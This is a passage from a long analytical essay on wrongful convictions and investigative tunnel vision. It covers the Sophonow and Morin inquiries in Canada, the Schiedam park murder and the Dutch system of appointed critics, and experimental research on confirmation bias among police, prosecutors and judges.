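On 23 December 1981, someone strangled 16-year-old Barbara Stoppel at the Winnipeg doughnut shop where she worked. Police arrested Thomas Sophonow in March 1982. His first jury could not agree, but a second convicted him in 1983 and a third in 1985. Manitoba's Court of Appeal overturned both convictions because the trial judges had not put his defence to the jury fairly. The second time, it acquitted him rather than order a fourth trial, because he had already spent 45 months in custody.

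The court had overturned Sophonow's conviction but had not corrected the errors in the investigation. His neighbours and workmates still thought of him as a murderer until June 2000, when police announced that he was not responsible and that they had another suspect. In Manitoba Justice's *Thomas Sophonow Inquiry Report* (2001), Peter Cory, a retired Supreme Court judge, examined what had gone wrong.

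Sophonow's alibi was that he had been delivering Christmas stockings to children in hospital. Cory considered when the defence had disclosed the alibi and how much of it the police already knew. Police, prosecutors and defence lawyers distrusted one another, and such distrust makes an alibi hard to use. Early disclosure lets the police check the alibi but also gives them a chance to talk the witnesses out of it, while late disclosure makes it look invented.

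Cory wanted the defence to disclose an alibi once it had studied the prosecution's evidence. Officers from outside the investigation would then interview the alibi witnesses on tape, without cross-examining them or suggesting that they were mistaken. The conversation about the Jessops' kitchen clock shows the risk of such suggestions.

One eyewitness, Norman Janower, was certain but wrong that Sophonow was the man he had seen at the shop. Cory therefore recommended line-ups of at least ten people, run by an officer who does not know which one is the suspect. Witnesses would view photographs one at a time, and officers would record the whole session. After a live line-up, officers would ask how sure the witness was before anyone could reinforce the choice. The albums that police showed the Delay boys would not have met most of these standards.

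### Two definitions and their remedies

Kaufman's *Recommendations* for the Commission on Proceedings Involving Guy Paul Morin defined tunnel vision as a "single-minded and overly narrow focus on a particular investigative or prosecutorial theory" that unreasonably colours how someone evaluates information and acts on it. Cory described an officer "so focussed upon an individual or incident that no other person or incident registers". Kaufman's definition covers evidence that the investigator sees and misjudges, while Cory's also covers leads the investigator never thinks of.

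The two reports made many similar recommendations:

| Problem | Kaufman, 1998 | Cory, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel vision | Training for police and prosecutors; no higher standing for officers who find the "best" suspect | A compulsory course for police every year |
| Alibis | Officers less involved in the case should check them | Officers outside the case should interview the witnesses on tape |
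| Jailhouse informants | No prosecution based only on an informant's unconfirmed evidence | A general ban, with rare exceptions and only one informant per case |
| Interviews | Record suspects at police stations, and important witnesses whose evidence may be disputed | Record all suspects, and generally exclude unrecorded statements |
| Physical evidence | Scientists should try to disprove a link to the suspect; the defence should be able to order confidential tests | If police use an object to link a suspect to a crime, they must carry out any test that could show where it came from |
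| Errors after trial | Consider letting appeal courts overturn a conviction because of a "lurking doubt" | Create an independent review body |

The measures on alibis and physical evidence look stronger than the annual training lecture because they give part of the work to someone else or require a particular test. The lecture relies on investigators to notice their own tunnel vision.

### Why the defence did not correct the error

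Police arrested Morin on 22 April 1985, almost seven weeks after the detectives had persuaded the Jessops to change their times. His lawyers could cross-examine Janet Jessop about the clock, but they could not find out what she would have remembered if nobody had suggested it was slow.

The defence also depended on police and prosecutors for information. In Morin's case, the police did not give the first prosecutor everything, and he failed to disclose some of what he had. Before the second trial, the judge refused the defence access to the complete police file. One detective had a tape of a witness admitting that she "almost did cartwheels" when police charged Morin, but neither the prosecutors nor the defence received it. In Sophonow's case, the defence should have received significant information about the jailhouse informants and one of the eyewitnesses.

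The Supreme Court's *Stinchcombe* decision of 1991 greatly strengthened the duty to disclose. But the defence had received substantial disclosure before Morin's second trial, and the jury still convicted him. Disclosure also can't reveal a lead that the police never followed. Prosecutors typically receive a file full of evidence against the accused and little about other suspects, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Understanding Tunnel Vision* (2018).

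The two sides also had unequal resources. The prosecution could draw on two police forces and a publicly funded laboratory. Kaufman's proposals for confidential testing and a register of independent experts suggest that the defence had trouble getting scientific help.

Under the law, the defence is now expected to fill some of these gaps. In 2017 a man convicted of murder complained that police had not tested every exhibit for DNA. Manitoba's Court of Appeal replied that his lawyers could have asked for more tests or arranged their own. That is fair if defence lawyers have the money and know what to test.

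More aggressive lawyers would not necessarily have saved Morin. Several witnesses told the inquiry that his lead lawyer at the second trial had annoyed the jury by attacking almost everyone who testified, although Kaufman thought a disquieting number of them deserved it. At the first trial, his lawyers had argued as a fallback that if he had killed Christine, he was insane. The prosecutors took this as confirmation of his guilt.

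Morin's lawyers had a motive to doubt the case and could question witnesses directly. But good cross-examination years later could not make up for the lack of a separate investigation in early 1985 and of a reliable record of the first interviews.

### What prosecutors did with the advice

A prosecutor who reviews the police's work should catch mistakes before the defence has to. In a 2006 report, Antonio Lamer, a former chief justice, examined how this check failed in three Newfoundland murder cases. In one case, the main investigator decided within 24 hours that Gregory Parsons had killed his mother. Lamer's contribution was to treat the culture of the whole prosecutors' office as a cause. He found a "Crown culture" there that accepted and supported the police's tunnel vision, according to the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Tunnel Vision* (2011).

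The *Report of the Working Group on the Prevention of Miscarriages of Justice* (2005), by Canada's Federal/Provincial/Territorial (FPT) Heads of Prosecutions Committee, recommended keeping police and prosecutors independent of each other and making second opinions available everywhere. It also recommended that, where possible, the prosecutor who advised that there were grounds for a charge should not take the case to court, though the committee acknowledged that some Canadian communities have only one prosecutor. Separating these roles would have suited Outreau, where Lesigne wrote the charges and then argued them at trial.

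The 2011 report kept this advice and called for offices that encourage contrarian thinking. The 2018 report went further and proposed a formal devil's advocate, who would review major cases separately from the prosecution team and start from the assumption that the accused is innocent. Canadian police already had a similar role in their method for managing major cases, but one person could hold it or it could simply be a "mindset" for the team. A mindset is much easier to neglect than a job. The Public Prosecution Service of Canada says that police have used the role successfully but gives no results. (The Netherlands has also tried appointed critics.)

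There is some evidence that prosecutors followed the advice. By 2011 every prosecution service had a policy on continuing to assess cases critically, and Alberta's policy was that prosecutors should consult uninvolved colleagues, especially about homicides. In British Columbia, Quebec and New Brunswick, a prosecutor must approve charges before police lay them, and a different prosecutor sometimes conducts the case. In a survey for the 2018 report, all the police agencies that replied and 75% of the prosecution services said their training covered tunnel vision, but only half of the police training institutes did.

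These figures measure policies and courses, not wrongful convictions. The 2018 report warned that education alone could not prevent tunnel vision. It also recommended that police and prosecutors collaborate closely early in a case. This may catch mistakes, but it may also lead the prosecutor to adopt the police's theory.

Court decisions add little information. The 2018 report quotes six, and the judge found that an investigator had tunnel vision in only one. In that case, from Alberta in 2017, a detective had complained that the accused was spreading false information in his community, but conceded that this information was the accused's claim to be innocent. Judges mainly ask whether the evidence proves guilt or the trial was fair, and one court in British Columbia said that the "police investigation is not on trial." The other five decisions therefore do not show that the problem is rare.

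### Tunnel vision as an excuse

Kaufman said he believed that no prosecutor or police officer had ever intended to convict an innocent person, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Morin Inquiry Report*. Morin replied that there had been blunders even without that intent. His reply points to a serious objection to the term "tunnel vision", which can make misconduct sound like an unfortunate state of mind. Cory, for example, compared tunnel vision to a virus that could infect anyone, and people do not usually blame a patient for catching a virus.

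Some of what happened to Morin was deliberate. The scientists concealed the contamination. McGuigan offered the two informants the chance not to testify, supposedly out of compassion. Kaufman found that McGuigan hoped they would turn down the offer and that the jury would find out, making them look more honest. Both turned it down, and the jury did find out. The scientists and McGuigan could believe Morin was guilty and still know that they were misleading people.

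Canadian prosecutors call the more serious form of tunnel vision "noble cause corruption", in which officials knowingly use falsehoods or improper methods because they believe the accused is guilty. According to the 2018 report, such officials are generally not dishonest or unethical.

Findley and Scott did much to popularise the psychological explanation, but they rejected it as an excuse. In a passage that the Public Prosecution Service of Canada quotes, they argue that because these biases are innate, officials have a greater duty to guard against them. An inquiry can therefore accept that an investigator sincerely believed in a suspect's guilt and still ask what the investigator knew, hid or invented. Kaufman's terms of reference barred him from ruling on anyone's civil or criminal responsibility, so he could answer only part of that question.

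### A commission without commissioners

Parliament adopted Cory's proposal for an independent review body in December 2024, more than twenty years after he made it. The law is named after David Milgaard, who spent 23 years in prison for a crime he did not commit, and his mother, Joyce. It creates a Miscarriage of Justice Review Commission to replace the justice minister in deciding which convictions return to court. In 24 years, the present system received 236 completed applications. The minister ordered 16 new trials and 18 new appeals and rejected two applications, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Canada takes next step toward independent reviews of wrongful convictions* (2026).

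The minister must find that a miscarriage of justice likely occurred. According to Department of Justice Canada's *The Miscarriage of Justice Review Commission*, the commission will need to find only that one may have occurred and that sending the case back is in the interest of justice. Law360's *Bill to form new Miscarriage of Justice Review Commission enacted into law* reported that the commission will also be able to summon witnesses and demand documents. It could therefore look for evidence missing from the file, a power the investigating chamber at Douai had but seldom used.

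However, applicants must normally appeal before applying, so the commission will review most errors years after the investigation. It could not have helped Sophonow clear his name after 1985, because he no longer had a conviction to review.

It cannot yet help anyone. The government began recruiting commissioners on 23 November 2026 and had still not appointed a chief commissioner.

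## The Schiedam park murder and appointed critics in Dutch investigations

The Netherlands has tried to put critics inside investigations. It did so after a murder case in Schiedam, near Rotterdam, in which every court up to the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of an innocent man.

The Dutch system is closer to the French one than to the Canadian. A public prosecutor leads the police investigation and is supposed to seek the truth, including by looking for evidence that helps the suspect. A judge called the *rechter-commissaris* rules on early detention and can question witnesses, but does not run the inquiry. Professional judges then try the case without a jury, relying heavily on the written file.

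### A witness the police did not believe

On 22 June 2000 a man seized two children in Schiedam's Beatrixpark and forced them into the bushes. He strangled Nienke, who was 10, with a shoelace. He also stabbed Maikel, who had just turned 11 and survived by pretending to be dead. Shortly after six o'clock Maikel walked out of the bushes and called to a man on a bridge, who stopped a passing cyclist. The cyclist, Kees B., rang the emergency number at 18.08.

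The fullest account of what followed is Posthumus (2005), an evaluation that Frits Posthumus wrote for the heads of the prosecution service. Maikel described the killer as a young white man with a very pale face and a lot of pimples. The police received about 620 tips and listed 547 possible suspects. Three tips in the first week named Wik H., who had committed a sexual offence in a nearby town the year before. The team gave him medium priority, and Posthumus found no sign that anyone investigated him.

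The team was more interested in Maikel. A child expert who often worked for the Rotterdam police thought the boy was hiding a big secret, and the investigators wondered whether he had taken part in the crime. In July two officers questioned him twice in a way that Posthumus called indecent. They left long silences, acted out the strangling and reproached him for not helping Nienke. The expert watched from the next room and did not intervene, which the officers took as permission to continue. Maikel stuck to his account, and they saw even this as a sign that he could adapt his story.

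Investigators in both cases judged witnesses by their own theory of the crime. They believed children too readily at Outreau and dismissed a child in Schiedam who was right. The doubts about Maikel remained after he was no longer a suspect, and they later made it possible to disregard everything he had said that cleared Kees B.

### Two confessions in one weekend

The police had reasonable grounds to investigate Kees B. He had been in the park, and in July they learned that he was sexually interested in children. Even when he denied the murder, he admitted that he had been cycling around looking for a child to approach. But he looked nothing like the man Maikel had described, and Maikel had seen him at the bridge minutes after the attack and had not pointed him out.

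Police arrested Kees B. on 5 September and questioned him for about eight hours on each of the next two days. His lawyer asked to attend further interviews. The judge had some sympathy for the request, but the prosecutor refused it. The investigators already thought Kees B. was unstable and easily influenced. A trainee prosecutor recalled the police warning that if they were too hard on him, he might even confess. The police still did not film the interviews.

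On the evening of Saturday 9 September he confessed, saying that he had come across the two children having sex and had killed the girl with a T-shirt. On Sunday morning he withdrew this, and nobody wrote the withdrawal down. That afternoon he confessed again, this time saying that he had threatened the children with a knife, made them undress and strangled the girl with his hands. After 11 September he always denied the crime.

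Officers filmed the later interviews with Kees B. while his lawyer watched on a screen. The team's leaders cut passages from the transcripts and marked them "not transcribed, not relevant", although someone had transcribed them. In many of the missing passages, Kees B. said he was innocent. Many other denials stayed in the file, so the cuts did not hide his position, but a reader would see it less often.

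Posthumus was convinced that the police had not used pressure that would be unacceptable whoever the suspect was, though he thought they might have needed to treat this man more gently. Kees B. said he had confessed because of the pressure, to end the nagging. Nobody can settle this without a recording, but sixteen hours of questioning in two days is a lot for someone whose interviewers expect him to give the answers they want.

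### The DNA of an unknown man

Scientists at the Netherlands Forensic Institute examined about a hundred items and found no trace of Kees B. They found DNA from an unknown third person, mixed with the children's own, on Nienke's left boot and under the fingernails of her left hand. They later estimated that the material under her nails had been there for no more than a day, because she bit her nails and had been playing with water.

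In January 2001 the scientists suggested taking DNA from more people around Nienke. The investigators refused because they thought it made no sense to keep searching when a suspect had confessed. At the trial the prosecutor used the lack of DNA against Kees B., arguing that only the culprit could know that he had left no traces.

The scientists later told the appeal prosecutor that in nine out of ten similar cases, they would expect to find the suspect's DNA. If that is right, the chance of finding none is 10% for a guilty man and close to 100% for a passer-by, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. Someone who was 90% sure of Kees B.'s guilt before the tests, or 9 to 1, should then have had odds of

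9 × 0.1 = 0.9,

or 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 47%. Nine in ten was only an estimate, and Posthumus noted that there was hardly any research on such questions. But the result clearly pointed towards innocence, and the prosecutor had presented it as pointing towards guilt.

Two of the scientists became so worried that they went to their directors, who took the matter to one of the heads of the prosecution service. The institute had never done this before. In July 2001, after the first conviction, the prosecutor met the scientists, and one of them told her she was holding the wrong man. She did not pass this on to the colleague handling the appeal.

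The two scientists disagreed about how much the DNA showed. One saw the same unknown man's DNA in other samples too, including the lace around Nienke's neck. The other, who had the final say on the report, considered those samples too poor to use, and the institute normally left such results out. That practice usually protects suspects from unreliable matches, but here it may have hidden evidence in a suspect's favour.

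Both scientists testified on appeal, but neither mentioned his doubts about Kees B.'s guilt, partly because nobody asked the right questions. The judges did have some of the information. Cleiren, a Leiden law professor who chairs the committee that advises on closed criminal cases, points out that a forensic report and the court hearings had already raised the possibility that the unknown person was the killer.

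A Rotterdam court sentenced Kees B. to eighteen years in prison and compulsory psychiatric treatment in May 2001. According to ProDemos' *Rechtenteller Informatiekaarten* (2016), the judges thought no single piece of evidence was convincing enough but the combination was irrefutable. But the pieces were not independent, because the confession influenced how the investigators read everything else, including the absence of DNA.

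The appeal court upheld the conviction in 2002, as did the Supreme Court in 2003. Kees B. then asked for the case to be reopened, arguing that the confessions were false and relying partly on the work of the legal psychologist Peter van Koppen (Merckelbach, Aben and colleagues, *Mag het ook een onsje meer zijn?*). The Supreme Court refused on 7 September 2004, though in August Wik H. had told the authorities about his own involvement. Prosecutors released Kees B. that December, and in April 2005 a court sentenced H. to twenty years. By then, more sensitive techniques had produced more DNA evidence than the first inquiry had.

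### What Posthumus found

Posthumus thought the police had kept the inquiry broad until Kees B.'s confessions and developed tunnel vision only afterwards. The team then shrank and investigated almost nobody else. Its leader and the prosecutor feared that pursuing other suspects would make the public think they doubted their own case.

Several members of the team had doubts. Nobody could construct a timeline that Kees B. fitted comfortably. If Maikel was right that the man had seized them soon after 17.15, Kees B. could not have done it. Many officers told Posthumus that they had been free to disagree, but he found very little sign that anyone had. Most had never seen the whole case. The experienced deputy leader was on holiday in September, and when he came back he tried to widen the inquiry but never said outright that he doubted Kees B.'s guilt.

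The deputy had asked for an outside review about a month after the murder. The team postponed it when Kees B. became a suspect and dropped it after his arrest, just when a review would have been most useful.

A reviewer might not have needed special insight. The team was building a database of possible suspects, and Posthumus found no evidence that anyone had searched it. A search could have identified local men with records for sexual offences who matched Maikel's description.

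The appeal prosecutor was the first person who demonstrably examined the case critically, and she drew up a long list of "questions and incongruities". The forensic scientists left their meeting with her expecting her to ask for an acquittal, but she asked the court to convict. Posthumus found this hard to understand and suspected that the gravity of the crime had outweighed her reasonable doubt.

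His terms of reference excluded the role of the judges, so he could explain how the prosecution came to present such a weak case, but not why two courts accepted it.

### Organised contradiction

Posthumus recommended that police and prosecutors organise *tegenspraak* (contradiction) in the most serious cases. Where guilt was not clear-cut, he wanted them to bring in outsiders with expertise in criminal investigation. These critics would examine the available information, ask questions and put forward arguments that the team had not considered. They could not later appear in court as independent experts.

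He thought critics mattered most once the police had a suspect and were preparing the case for trial. Detectives who are still looking for a suspect have to consider several possibilities, but once they have a suspect, their work gives them little reason to consider others. Under his proposal, prosecutors would have a critic by this stage. He did not propose letting critics order a test or block a prosecution, so they could only try to persuade.

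The authorities launched a reform programme in November 2005 and a second one for prosecutors in 2010. Liedenbaum, De Poot and colleagues describe both in *Focus in de opsporing*, a study for the justice ministry's research centre. The measures apply mainly to the large teams that investigate killings and very serious sexual offences. Besides appointing critics, these teams must record their decisions and the reasons for them, work with several scenarios, and include exculpatory evidence in the file. An analyst tests the chosen line of inquiry and tries to refute the evidence for each scenario. Prosecutors can take a difficult case to a panel of colleagues called a reflection chamber.

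These measures partly make up for the critics' lack of power. In Schiedam, the police kept a log of almost 600 pages that recorded who had done what but not why, so a critic reading it could not have challenged the decision to stop looking for other suspects.

### What the critics achieved

Salet and Terpstra (2013), in *Tegenspraak bij de politie*, studied 26 of these reviews and interviewed police representatives. They found that the critics had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. They still recommended continuing the reviews, although they took up scarce police resources.

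The main difficulty they identified was deciding how closely a critic should work with the team. A critic who keeps away from the team stays independent but knows less about the case, and detectives can easily dismiss an outsider who has missed something. One who spends weeks with the team understands the case better but may come to share its assumptions, and will find it more awkward to tell colleagues that they have the wrong man.

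Salet's *Framing en interactie in grootschalige rechercheonderzoeken* later examined how detectives construct a case and where their reasoning is vulnerable. It used the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of a frame, the understanding of a situation that gives each new fact its meaning. The idea suggests another reason why critics achieve little. A critic who works from a file shaped by the detectives' frame may correct only details of a theory that is wrong as a whole.

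A limited effect could still be worth having. One extra search might have led the Schiedam team to Wik H., and a review costs far less than a wrongful conviction. But 26 reviews cannot show how often critics prevent one, because wrongful convictions are rare and usually come to light years later. (Laboratory studies of devil's advocates can at least compare groups with and without one.)

Liedenbaum and colleagues studied whether the reforms created the conditions for preventing tunnel vision. They worked in three police units and three prosecution offices, followed a new investigation in each unit, examined a closed one and held 64 interviews and conversations. They did not try to measure whether tunnel vision had become rarer, because nobody had measured it before the reforms and there was no comparison group. They also noted that a sensible focus is hard to tell from tunnel vision during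 an investigation, which makes it hard for a critic to know when to insist.

### A critic is not a defence lawyer

*Wrongful Convictions and Inquisitorial Process* (Brants, 2013) treats the Netherlands as an example of how inquisitorial systems rely on the state's integrity. The defence investigates little itself, so the judges have to trust the prosecutor to give them anything that might help the suspect. *Truth-finding, procedural traditions and cultural trust in the Netherlands and England* (Brants and Field) examines the role of such "cultural trust" in wrongful convictions. Trust saves time and money when officials deserve it. In Schiedam, it meant that the forensic scientists' doubts reached the court only if the prosecutor chose to pass them on.

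A system that appoints a critic from the police still relies on the state, because one official checks another. But such a critic has better access than a defence lawyer. Kees B.'s lawyer could not attend the interviews that produced the confessions, did not know about the scientists' doubts, and needed the prosecutor or a judge to agree to further DNA tests. A critic with the full police file could have learned of the scientists' proposal in January 2001 and supported it months before the trial.

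But a critic can lose the argument and still feel they have done their job, which is harder for a defence lawyer whose client will go to prison. The appeal prosecutor's decision shows why this matters. She had access to the evidence, some distance from the original team and far more power than any appointed critic, and had found the weaknesses herself. But it was not her job to get Kees B. acquitted, and she decided that the case was good enough. This is only one case, and his lawyer, whose job was to get him acquitted, also failed to persuade two courts.

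A critic is also less independent than a lawyer. Even a critic from another district belongs to the same profession as the detectives and may need their goodwill in a later case. Employers can reduce this problem by choosing critics from far away, but that worsens the dilemma of distance and involvement.

The most important difference between an appointed critic and a defence lawyer is probably that the lawyer can force a decision. An investigation team can ignore its critic's advice, and if that advice stays inside the police, the judges will never know that the team rejected it. A court has to rule on a lawyer's request, and the lawyer can appeal if the ruling is wrong. Burgaud's refusals at Outreau show that the right to a ruling is worth little when the investigator makes the ruling.

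Posthumus also suggested considering whether the defence needed a stronger position on DNA testing. For this to have helped in Schiedam, the lawyer would have needed to know what testing the scientists had proposed and be able to ask a judge outside the investigation to order it. The testing could then have gone ahead without the prosecutor first changing her mind about Kees B.

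## Experiments on investigators, alone and against an opponent

Psychologists can give many people the same case, change one thing about it for some of them and compare the answers. This is a small-scale version of a test that is impossible in a real inquiry, such as rerunning the Schiedam investigation without Kees B.'s confessions to see whether the police would have found Wik H. Most of these experiments study one person weighing evidence alone, but a few, mostly older, compare a single investigator with two opposing sides.

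### The same evidence under two theories

Ask and Granhag (2005), in *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, gave 50 criminal investigators and 68 students a homicide case in which the main suspect was a woman. Some first read that she had a motive, jealousy, while others read that somebody else might have done it. Everyone then saw the same evidence, some of which could point either way. A locked door, for instance, might mean that she was the killer or that she had shut the killer out.

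The students interpreted the evidence in line with whichever theory they had seen first, but the investigators found it incriminating under both theories, according to Ask (2006), a doctoral thesis that includes the experiment.

This is not reassuring about the police, but it isn't evidence that the first theory misled them. They may already have been inclined to think the suspect guilty, since detectives usually meet suspects after someone has found a reason to suspect them. The sample was also small. If half of the investigators saw each theory, each group had 25 people, and an experiment of that size reliably detects only large differences.

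Another study in the thesis found clearer signs of bias in professionals. Forty-nine investigators judged a witness who either supported or contradicted the main theory of a homicide. They considered the contradicting witness less reliable, although both witnesses had the same background and had seen events under the same conditions. Investigators under time pressure held more firmly to their existing beliefs. The custody judges at Boulogne, who sometimes ruled at one in the morning, worked under much more pressure than the investigators in the study.

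Some kinds of evidence are easier to explain away than others. In *The 'elasticity' of criminal evidence*, Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) gave police trainees a suspect and then one new piece of evidence from DNA, a photograph or a witness. Rebelius (2011), in *Investigator bias*, puts the number of trainees at 117. When the new evidence contradicted their suspicion, the trainees rated it as less reliable and thought of more arguments against it. The effect was strongest for witness evidence.

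The witness had stood ten metres away. Some trainees argued that this made the identification unreliable, while others argued that anyone ought to see what a person looks like from that distance. Both arguments are reasonable, so a trainee could pick whichever one suited the theory. The researchers used the term elasticity for the extent to which someone can justify a subjective reading of the evidence. Trainees whose witness contradicted the theory even lowered their opinion of witness evidence in general.

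In *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence*, Ask, Reinhard and colleagues (2011) tested an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. An investigator can get rid of the discomfort by doubting the new evidence or by giving up the theory, and a witness is easier to doubt than a DNA profile. Law students showed much the same difference between witnesses and DNA as the police trainees had.

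Almost all the evidence against the thirteen innocent people at Outreau was elastic. But these experiments measured only how reliable people thought the evidence was. The prosecutor in Schiedam accepted the laboratory's result and still used the missing DNA against Kees B. People can also disagree about what the laboratory found. Itiel Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes tests in which fingerprint examiners reached conflicting conclusions about the same prints after learning irrelevant facts about the case.

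### Questions from someone who expects guilt

An investigator also produces evidence by asking questions. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, paired 104 psychology students as suspects and interrogators. Half the suspects had carried out a mock theft and half were innocent. The researchers led half the interrogators to believe most suspects were guilty, and the other half that most were innocent.

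Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. The difference was greatest when the suspect was innocent, possibly because interrogators who were sure of guilt mistook an innocent person's convincing denials of the theft for stubbornness.

Another 78 students then listened to tapes of the interrogators, the suspects or both. They thought suspects who had faced a guilt-expecting interrogator sounded more defensive and somewhat more guilty. So the interrogators' expectations influenced listeners who didn't know what the researchers had told the interrogators. In Hill, Memon and McGeorge (2008), suspects also seemed more nervous and less plausible when the questions presumed guilt, and the effect was again stronger for innocent people.

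The participants were students in a laboratory, with only thirteen pairs in each of the four groups, and nobody risked prison. But the mechanism is a serious problem for any review that relies on a written file, as the appeal judges' review at Douai did.

The interrogators in this experiment expected guilt because a researcher had encouraged them to. In *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2018) looked for a part of ordinary police work that would have the same effect, and chose the decision to apprehend a suspect, which is the first step towards detention in Swedish law.

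Sixty Swedish police officers, with one to 39 years of experience as investigators, read twelve one-page cases. The researchers had tested the cases beforehand to make sure that readers would be about equally divided over whether to apprehend the suspect. The officer made that decision in four cases, a colleague had made it in another four, and a prosecutor had made it in the remaining four. The officers then wrote six questions for the suspect. In a case where a man's partner accused him of assault, for example, "What happened in the apartment?" is neutral, whereas "Why did you push Linda into the wall?" presumes guilt. Raters who did not know about the decision scored each question from 1 (presumes innocence) to 7 (presumes guilt). The officers also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they trusted the suspect's denial or confession.

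| Who decided | Questions: apprehended | Questions: not apprehended | Trust: apprehended | Trust: not apprehended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer | 5.30 | 4.22 | 2.83 | 3.66 |
| A colleague | 5.17 | 4.47 | 3.22 | 3.30 |
| A prosecutor | 5.22 | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.96 |

The questions were on average 0.8 of a point more accusing when the suspect had been apprehended, a large effect by the standards of this research (a correlation of 0.59). The effect was even larger among sixty law and psychology students. About half of the officers guessed that the study was about objectivity or bias, but this made no detectable difference to their answers.

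The gap is widest where the officers themselves had decided to apprehend the suspect. They may have been defending their own decisions or, more simply, an officer who thought a man was lying may have both apprehended and distrusted him, with no bias involved. Lidén and her colleagues found no sign that officers had apprehended mainly in the cases that made everybody suspicious, but this check does not rule out that each officer was suspicious of different people.

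The rows for colleagues and prosecutors are better evidence, because the researchers chose which suspects were apprehended. In those rows, apprehension still made the questions about 0.7 of a point more accusing, but it hardly changed how much the officers trusted the suspect. The trust ratings are somewhat hard to interpret, since two of the twelve suspects had confessed, and an officer who presumes guilt should trust a confession more. Officers apparently questioned a man as if he were guilty because someone else had apprehended him, without trusting him much less. They may have done this out of habit as much as conviction, but the suspect would face the same accusing questions either way.

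Officers also chose six questions from a list of twelve, half of them neutral, and apprehension had no effect on their choices. In a third experiment, 60 psychology students either wrote their own questions or used the list. Those who wrote their own scored 4.07 on a scale from 0 to 6, while those who used the list scored 2.34. Lidén and colleagues concluded that choosing questions is less demanding than writing them, which leaves people more attention for spotting loaded ones.

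The two scores are not quite comparable. The score for the list was simply the number of guilt-presuming questions someone chose, so six neutral questions scored 0. But when independent judges rated the listed questions, even the neutral ones averaged 1.69 on the same scale, and the guilt-presuming ones 4.84. Using those ratings, the students with the list would have scored

(2.34 × 4.84 + 3.66 × 1.69) / 6 ≈ 2.9.

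About a third of the gap therefore comes from the scoring method. The rest is substantial, but a list with six neutral questions may help simply by supplying those questions.

### When the person who detained also judges

The same three researchers tested Swedish prosecutors in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter* (2019). The prosecutors were fairly balanced before and during the decision to charge a suspect, but favoured guilt once they had pressed charges. Sixty students who did the same task favoured guilt throughout when the suspect was under arrest, so training or experience may have helped the prosecutors stay balanced up to the point of charging. The prosecutors' shift after charging supports the Canadian advice that the prosecutor who approves a charge should not argue it in court.

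Their experiment on judges is the most relevant to France. Sixty-four Swedish judges read eight cases. In some they decided whether to detain the defendant before trial, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. They then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and gave a verdict. They rated detained defendants as less trustworthy. They also rated the incriminating evidence and the evidence as a whole as stronger, and were more likely to convict, when they had ordered the detention themselves than when a colleague had ordered it.

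Judges detain people when the case against them looks strong, so even without bias they would be expected to convict those people more often than people detained by someone else. The experiment cannot fully separate this effect from bias, which was also the problem with the police officers who made their own decisions. The distinction may not matter much for designing a court, because a judge who has already found the evidence strong no longer reads it fresh, whatever the reason. The result supports the French decision in 2000 to take detention away from the investigating judge, and Taubira's objection to letting the same panel of three investigate a suspect and detain him.

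Changing the decision-maker had a weaker effect in the police experiment than in the one with judges, and in both the new person knew the previous decision. That knowledge can itself bias the new person. Kerstholt and Eikelboom (2007) asked independent crime analysts to review a realistic investigation. Analysts who knew the team's working theory were influenced by it, and those with about seven years' experience did no better than those with seven months. Lacombe likewise inherited Burgaud's theory, file and list of refusals when taking over the Outreau case.

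### How one belief props up another

Charman, Kavetski and Mueller (2017) studied how people judge a suspect's guilt as evidence accumulates. They tested 89 American police officers with an average of 20 years' experience, and 227 students for comparison. Participants read about a crime with one piece of evidence that incriminated the suspect, cleared him or did neither, and estimated how likely he was to be guilty. They then assessed four ambiguous items: an alibi, a handwriting comparison, an informant's story and a composite picture of the criminal. According to FIU News' *Guilty until proven innocent* (2018), officers who were initially more convinced of the suspect's guilt believed the informant more and saw a closer match in both the handwriting and the picture. These judgements were in turn associated with a stronger belief in guilt at the end. Charman calls this a snowball effect.

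The reported link between officers' first beliefs and their later ratings may partly reflect temperament, since an officer who suspects everybody will score high on both. Temperament does not as easily explain why even officers who had started with evidence clearing the suspect, and had thought him probably innocent, moved towards guilt after reading the four ambiguous items, none of which proved much. A suspect at Outreau whose file contained a rumour, a vague identification and a psychologist's profile similarly faced several pieces of weak evidence.

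The legal scholar Dan Simon has the most developed explanation of how this happens, which he calls coherence-based reasoning. He argues that as people begin to favour a verdict, their opinion of each piece of evidence shifts to fit it. Eventually the evidence on one side looks strong and the evidence on the other looks weak, which makes the decision feel easier than it was. On the usual view, influence runs only from the evidence to the verdict, as people assess each piece and add up the results.

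Simon, Snow and Read (2004) had participants rate items of evidence separately, then again as parts of a single theft case. By the time people reached a verdict, their ratings had moved towards it, whichever verdict it was. Changing a single item, such as whether a DNA test incriminated or cleared the suspect, also changed what they thought of unrelated items. Greenspan and Scurich (2016) found a similar dependence between whether people think a confession was voluntary and the other evidence in the case.

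Some of this is perfectly rational. If a DNA test shows that a man was at the scene, a witness who said she saw him there was probably right, and it makes sense to think better of her eyesight. The mistake is to count the improvement as new evidence against him. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 10, and an informant and an eyewitness each have a likelihood ratio of 4. If they are independent, the odds become

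1/10 × 4 × 4 = 1.6,

a probability of 62%. Now suppose that a detective believes the informant more because of the eyewitness, and the eyewitness more because of the informant, and treats each as having a ratio of 6:

1/10 × 6 × 6 = 3.6,

or 78%. No evidence has been added. The detective has used each item twice, once in its own right and once as support for the other.

Coherence makes weak pieces of evidence seem to support one another independently when they don't. This may be how the Rotterdam judges came to find the weak pieces of evidence against Kees B. irrefutable when combined.

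### Null results and disagreements

By January 2020, psychologists had published about thirty papers on how people weigh the evidence in a whole criminal case. Eighteen of them involved police officers, judges or other professionals, or used real police documents, and only two of those came from the United States. Samples ran from a dozen people to several hundred. Nearly all the studies used short written cases, and researchers measured bias in so many ways that it is hard to give an average effect size.

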